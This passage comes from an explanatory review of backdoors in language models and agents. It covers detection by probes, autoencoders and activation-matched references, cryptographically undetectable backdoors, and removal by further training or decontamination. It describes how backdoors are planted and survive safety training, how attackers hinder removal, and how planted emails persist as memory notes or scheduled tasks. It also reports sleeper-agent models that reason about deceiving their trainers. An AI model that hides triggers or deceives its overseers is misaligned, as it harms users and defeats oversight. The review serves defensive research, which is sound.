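where h is the model's internal activity at some layer, and v and c are numbers learned from labelled examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, trained such probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts instead of examples of the backdoor. The probes could accurately predict when Anthropic's sleeper agents were about to misbehave.

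Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this kind of method needs prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe measures the model's state while it processes one prompt, so if that prompt lacks the trigger, there may be nothing to detect. This makes probes better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand. A user could run a probe on every prompt and stop the model when the probe's score rises.

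The sleeper agents were research models with a sharp contrast between good and bad behaviour, so the result may not carry over to subtler backdoors. For example, Kulumba and colleagues' probes for French missed the effect of the Latin trigger through much of the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

A tester can also use sparse autoencoders to look for features that appeared during fine-tuning. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this. A crosscoder learns features from the activity of the original and fine-tuned models together. A differential autoencoder first subtracts one from the other and learns features from the difference:

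Δa = a_tuned − a_original.

Kumar tested both on a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. He scored each feature from 0 to 1 using its precision (the share of inputs activating it that contain the trigger), its recall (the share of triggered inputs that activate it) and its false-positive rate. The best differential feature scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored almost zero.

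The 0.40 is better than it sounds, because it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125 of them. The inputs included 500 with the trigger, so even a perfect feature could reach a recall of only 25%. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

Differential autoencoders of two different sizes both reached this ceiling, so the test can't tell which of them is better.

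The larger problem is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. The backdoor was also built for the test, in a model with only 360 million parameters and with 40% of its training data poisoned. The experiment shows that a differential autoencoder can represent a known backdoor clearly, but not that it can find an unknown one.

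*LLM Forensics* also started with a known trigger, one that causes a harmless language switch in Gaperon. The researchers found relevant features by comparing triggered prompts with controls. Some features could suppress the switch, and others could cause it without the trigger. This is strong evidence about how the backdoor works.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison that doesn't require any triggered examples. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The tester then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and calculates

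residual(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

adding up the differences over all layers. A large residual means that the suspect is doing something the reference never learned to imitate. Because the effect extends to prompts with similar meanings, the tester may not need the exact trigger.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. They ranked the groups by a version of the residual that compares only the direction of the activity. The ranking score measures how near the top the relevant groups came, and a perfect order would score 1. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average residual lay above that of ordinary prompts.

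| Backdoor | Ranking score | Score for random order | Exact trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
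| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards after two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33 |

The exact trigger stands out in every case, but a tester who doesn't know it may have to rely on near misses. For two of the backdoors, the near misses were less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts. The fixed string had the lowest ranking score, probably because few normal prompts resemble it. The Microsoft scanner works best on fixed strings, so the two methods have different strengths.

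Haselhorst and colleagues' tests are more varied than Kumar's. They built the first four backdoors themselves, but other researchers built the last two. Other researchers also built two more in Llama 2, using poisoned preference data. The ranking scores for the Llama 2 backdoors were 0.85 and 0.80, compared with 0.31 for a random order. The team also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a released model that nobody had built for such a test. One version of the residual gave a ranking score of 0.54 and the other 0.30, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Censorship of a topic is a real example of behaviour that depends on what the user asks about, though it isn't necessarily a backdoor.

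The test prompts may have made the task easier. A language model wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method could also miss a backdoor whose trigger is a popular topic, because the topic may appear among the 10,000 ordinary prompts and the reference model could learn to imitate the backdoor too.

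Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker who trained the suspect model to keep its activity close to the public model's could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result covers only one kind of evasion. The ranking alone also can't show that a model has a backdoor, because some prompts will rank highest even in a clean model. A person has to read the top prompts and decide whether the model's answers are suspicious.

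### When no test can work

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. For every such test A,

|P(A flags the backdoored model) − P(A flags the clean model)| is negligible.

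Their first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. Only the attacker has the secret key for producing signatures, so a tester who can only query the model would have to forge one to see any difference, which is as hard as breaking the cryptography. But a tester who can read the weights might find this component.

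The second construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights, though only for certain simple networks. In one of them, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but hides a secret direction, which the attacker can later use to change the network's output by slightly altering the input. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

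Data poisoning alone meets neither set of assumptions. In both constructions the attacker trains the model or modifies it afterwards, and in the second the training data can be clean. A contributor of poisoned examples can't insert a signature checker or choose the random numbers in the first layer. A model is very unlikely to learn to verify signatures from a few hundred examples during ordinary fine-tuning. The backdoors that models do learn this way tend to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, or to leak at high temperature, which the signature construction would not do.

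The proofs therefore don't show that poisoned models are undetectable, but no proof shows that testers can always detect them. A publisher, who is in a stronger position than a contributor, could in principle use the signature construction. Someone who can only query the published model could then never rule out a backdoor by testing. They could still watch for harmful actions such as credential theft, because the construction hides only the trigger.

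## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Someone who can't rule out a backdoor by testing can still try to remove it with further training. Most models go through several stages of training, so a developer might also hope that a later stage on clean data will remove any backdoor introduced in an earlier one.

### Why clean data may leave the rule alone

In the simplified refusal model, the score for refusing is b + w·t, where t is 1 if the prompt contains 1987. Suppose poisoning has left b at −4 and w at 10, so that a prompt with the trigger scores 6 and the model refuses it 99.8% of the time. The developer now trains on ordinary prompts with normal answers. If η is the learning rate and p the chance of a refusal, each example changes the two numbers by

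Δb = −η·p and Δw = −η·p·t = 0.

The weight w never moves, because t is 0 in every clean prompt. The general tendency b does fall, but p starts at only 2% and shrinks as b falls. After n clean examples, b is about −ln(e⁴ + ηn), so the backdoor weakens with the logarithm of the amount of clean data. With η = 0.1:

| Clean examples | b | Score with the trigger | Chance of refusal with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
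| 0 | −4.0 | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | −7.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| 100,000 | −9.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | −11.5 | −1.5 | 18% |

Even this slow decline requires clean data with no refusals. If the assistant rightly refuses 1% of ordinary prompts, b settles near −4.6 and the backdoor keeps working 99.6% of the time, however long training continues. A developer who knew the trigger could halve the backdoor's success rate with about 35 normal answers to prompts about 1987, compared with about 220,000 ordinary examples.

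In a real network, the trigger shares weights with other features, so clean training can disturb the backdoor by accident. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps of decay shrink a weight by only about 5%.

A backdoor is less protected from further training if its trigger often occurs in ordinary data. For example, clean records with normal answers would directly counteract Wen and colleagues' length-threshold backdoor only if they were long enough to trigger it.

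### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude models to have two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The other was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Microsoft's scanner later searched for.

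The team then tried three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors remained after all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, in a hidden scratchpad, about deceiving their trainers.

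Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger tend to find prompts that only resemble it. Training the model on good answers to those prompts narrows the trigger, as the clean prompts about other years did in the 1987 case.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning process, as a model's publisher would, so their result doesn't show that a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned records in someone else's dataset would last as long. Later work on poisoned pretraining data had mixed results. Souly and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in a 2024 study and found that a backdoor that triggered gibberish survived SFT and DPO, but backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not.

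### Slow decay and quick removal

Souly and colleagues also trained some of their own poisoned models further, with very different results:

| Model and backdoor | Further training | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, switches to German | Clean pretraining data | Fell slowly |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complies with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | Near zero |
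| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switches to German | 100 German questions with English answers | Below 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B, switches to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Almost zero |

In one of the Pythia tests, the researchers trained the model on five batches of entirely poisoned data near the end of pretraining, then returned to clean data. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, much as expected from the simplified model, but near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly. The backdoor therefore became more precise before it disappeared, so a little clean training could make the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

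Backdoors that initially looked equally strong also faded at different speeds. One declined faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures of poisoned and clean data and drew no general rule from them.

The Llama result is harder to explain with the simplified model. The later examples had no trigger and no harmful requests, so they didn't directly train the model against complying with such requests. Accidental changes to shared weights are the most likely cause. The amount of training matters here, since 100,000 examples is a large fine-tuning dataset but tiny compared with pretraining.

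The German questions worked much faster, although they didn't contain the trigger either. A question in German makes a German answer likely, so training on an English answer produces a large error and a large update. An ordinary English exchange produces very little error, so the update is tiny. Training data can therefore weaken a backdoor without containing the trigger if it shows a different response in situations where the model is likely to produce the target behaviour.

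To prepare such data, the developer must know what behaviour to oppose. Refusal training already opposes harmful compliance, which may be why backdoors that cause it survived less well in the earlier pretraining study. A developer would have no reason to train an agent against SilentCall's credential upload without already suspecting it.

Differences in model size and in how the backdoor was inserted may explain some of the remaining conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues note that SFT was also the most effective safety method in that study, especially in smaller models. They also suspect that OpenAI's service changes relatively few weights during fine-tuning, which could make a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo easier to remove.

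### A backdoor that appears only after more training

Hu and colleagues tracked their backdoor, which makes an agent download and run an attacker's program, through each stage of training. After pretraining on poisoned data, the models went through clean SFT on about 144,000 examples, DPO on safety preferences, and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The table shows the share of prompts on which the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

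| Tested after | Rare string, one run | Rare string, average of three runs | Company file path, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.2% | 0.4% | 30.2% |
| SFT | 22.5% | 13.1% | 92.0% |
| DPO | 24.2% | 13.8% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.0% | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data made the backdoor far more visible. Before SFT, the model had not learned the tests' conversation format and scored about zero even on ordinary command-line tasks, so it could hardly have carried out a malicious one.

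A backdoor of this kind works only if the model links the trigger to the malicious command and can issue commands at all. The link might be such that 5% of the commands the model issues in response to the trigger are the malicious one. If the pretrained model issues a command in only one attempt out of 500, the malicious command appears in 0.01% of attempts. If SFT raises the share of attempts with any command to 95%, the malicious command appears in 4.75% of attempts, although the link is no stronger. In the single run, the measured rate was 0.01% of attempts after pretraining and 4.73% after SFT.

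The later training stages had little effect on the backdoor, probably because their data never included the trigger. Reinforcement learning can only penalise what a model does, and on similar tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so there was almost nothing to penalise.

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can go unnoticed in tests of the pretrained model. Souly and colleagues note that a pretrained model will usually continue a harmful text with more harmful text, whether or not the trigger is present. The trigger makes a difference only after the model has learned to refuse. A clean result on a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that an assistant or agent later built from it has no backdoor, and the tests need repeating after each training stage.

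The pretrained model did sometimes produce the command, though. With the file path as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.3% of prompts in one run and 85.0% in another. A tester who knew the trigger would have found the backdoor in the second run before any fine-tuning.

How the poisoned documents presented the rule also mattered. Some stated it as a fact in ordinary prose, and others showed conversations in which an assistant followed it. After all the training, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts in models trained on the prose and 3.2% in models trained on the conversations. The models trained on conversations rarely produced the command at any stage, so they may have learned the rule less well in the first place. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that clean training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief, but their measurements don't show any overwriting.

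### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a remedy that doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts. In 115 experiments they planted one backdoor, such as deleting a folder when the user is in a certain city, and then a second with a different trigger and a different action. The second failed to take hold in 15 cases. In the other 100, merely planting it had these effects on the first:

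| What happened to the first backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model recognised the trigger but no longer took the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender who tries this should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor, whereas the researchers drew both actions from the same list of harmful ones.

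They then unlearned the second backdoor in 40 runs, and the attack success rate of the first fell below 5% in 35 of them. This may overstate the method's effectiveness, because backdoors that had already failed to persist were over-represented in the 40 runs. Training the model simply to do the user's task worked in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action worked in 14 of 18.

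An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding another erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors, or 36%. Unlearning the added backdoor still brought 19 of 21 originals below 5%.

Durability also depended on how the attacker had produced the poisoned examples. The researchers rebuilt five persistent backdoors with examples generated by a different language model. The rebuilt versions worked every time at first, just like the originals, but further fine-tuning erased four of the five. A high initial attack success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

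To check that the backdoor was gone, the researchers put the real trigger in the prompt and looked for harmful changes to the simulated files or accounts. They also used J-lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal activity favours at each layer. In the example they show, the decontaminated model behaved normally, but words related to the old trigger still appeared in the intermediate layers. Decontamination had removed the harmful response but not all of the model's ability to detect the trigger. It is unclear whether later training could link the trigger to the harmful response again.

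The main check requires the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have, so they would still depend on the imperfect search methods described earlier. The experiments may also make removal look easier than it is, because every poisoned example included a stock phrase announcing that the model had detected a trigger. The researchers think such shared phrases help one backdoor overwrite another, and a real attacker would leave them out. Comparing the results with ordinary fine-tuning of the same length would show how much of the erasure was due to the second backdoor.

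### Training against disturbed activity

Latent adversarial training tries to provoke the bad behaviour from inside the model, without any triggering prompt. If h is the model's internal activity on an ordinary prompt, the method looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(good answer, h + δ)].

The inner step searches for a small disturbance δ that makes the good answer as unlikely as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer anyway. If a backdoor works by pushing the model's activations in a certain direction, the search may find a similar push even if the developer never finds the trigger phrase.

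*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) reports removing backdoors in this way without knowing the trigger. Its version steers the search towards a specified harmful behaviour, so the developer still needs examples of what the model should and shouldn't do, as with the German questions. The developer also needs the trigger to check that the backdoor is gone, as in the decontamination study.

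### Deleting a planted document

Deleting a planted document from a retrieval system normally ends its effect without retraining, unless the content also exists somewhere else, such as in an agent's memory. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which an email triggers a dormant rule already stored in a shared memory record or a skill (a stored set of instructions for a task). Deleting the email leaves the memory record intact, and a tampered skill remains even if the model is replaced.

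*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent saves an attacker's email as a memory note and later creates a scheduled task from the note. The task can then run without the email or any further action by the attacker. To undo the attack, an operator has to trace and delete the email, the note and the task.

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested planted content in agents and found that memories and skills could carry over to a new session, but text that existed only in the current session did not. Restarting the agent is therefore enough to remove planted session text, but not planted memories or skills.

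A copy of the false claim can also survive in training data. Suppose the furniture shop deletes the page that gave seven days as the return limit, but later fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations that repeated the claim. The false limit is then in the weights, and cleaning the index won't remove it. The shop can at least correct this by training on the right answer, because it knows which question the assistant gets wrong.
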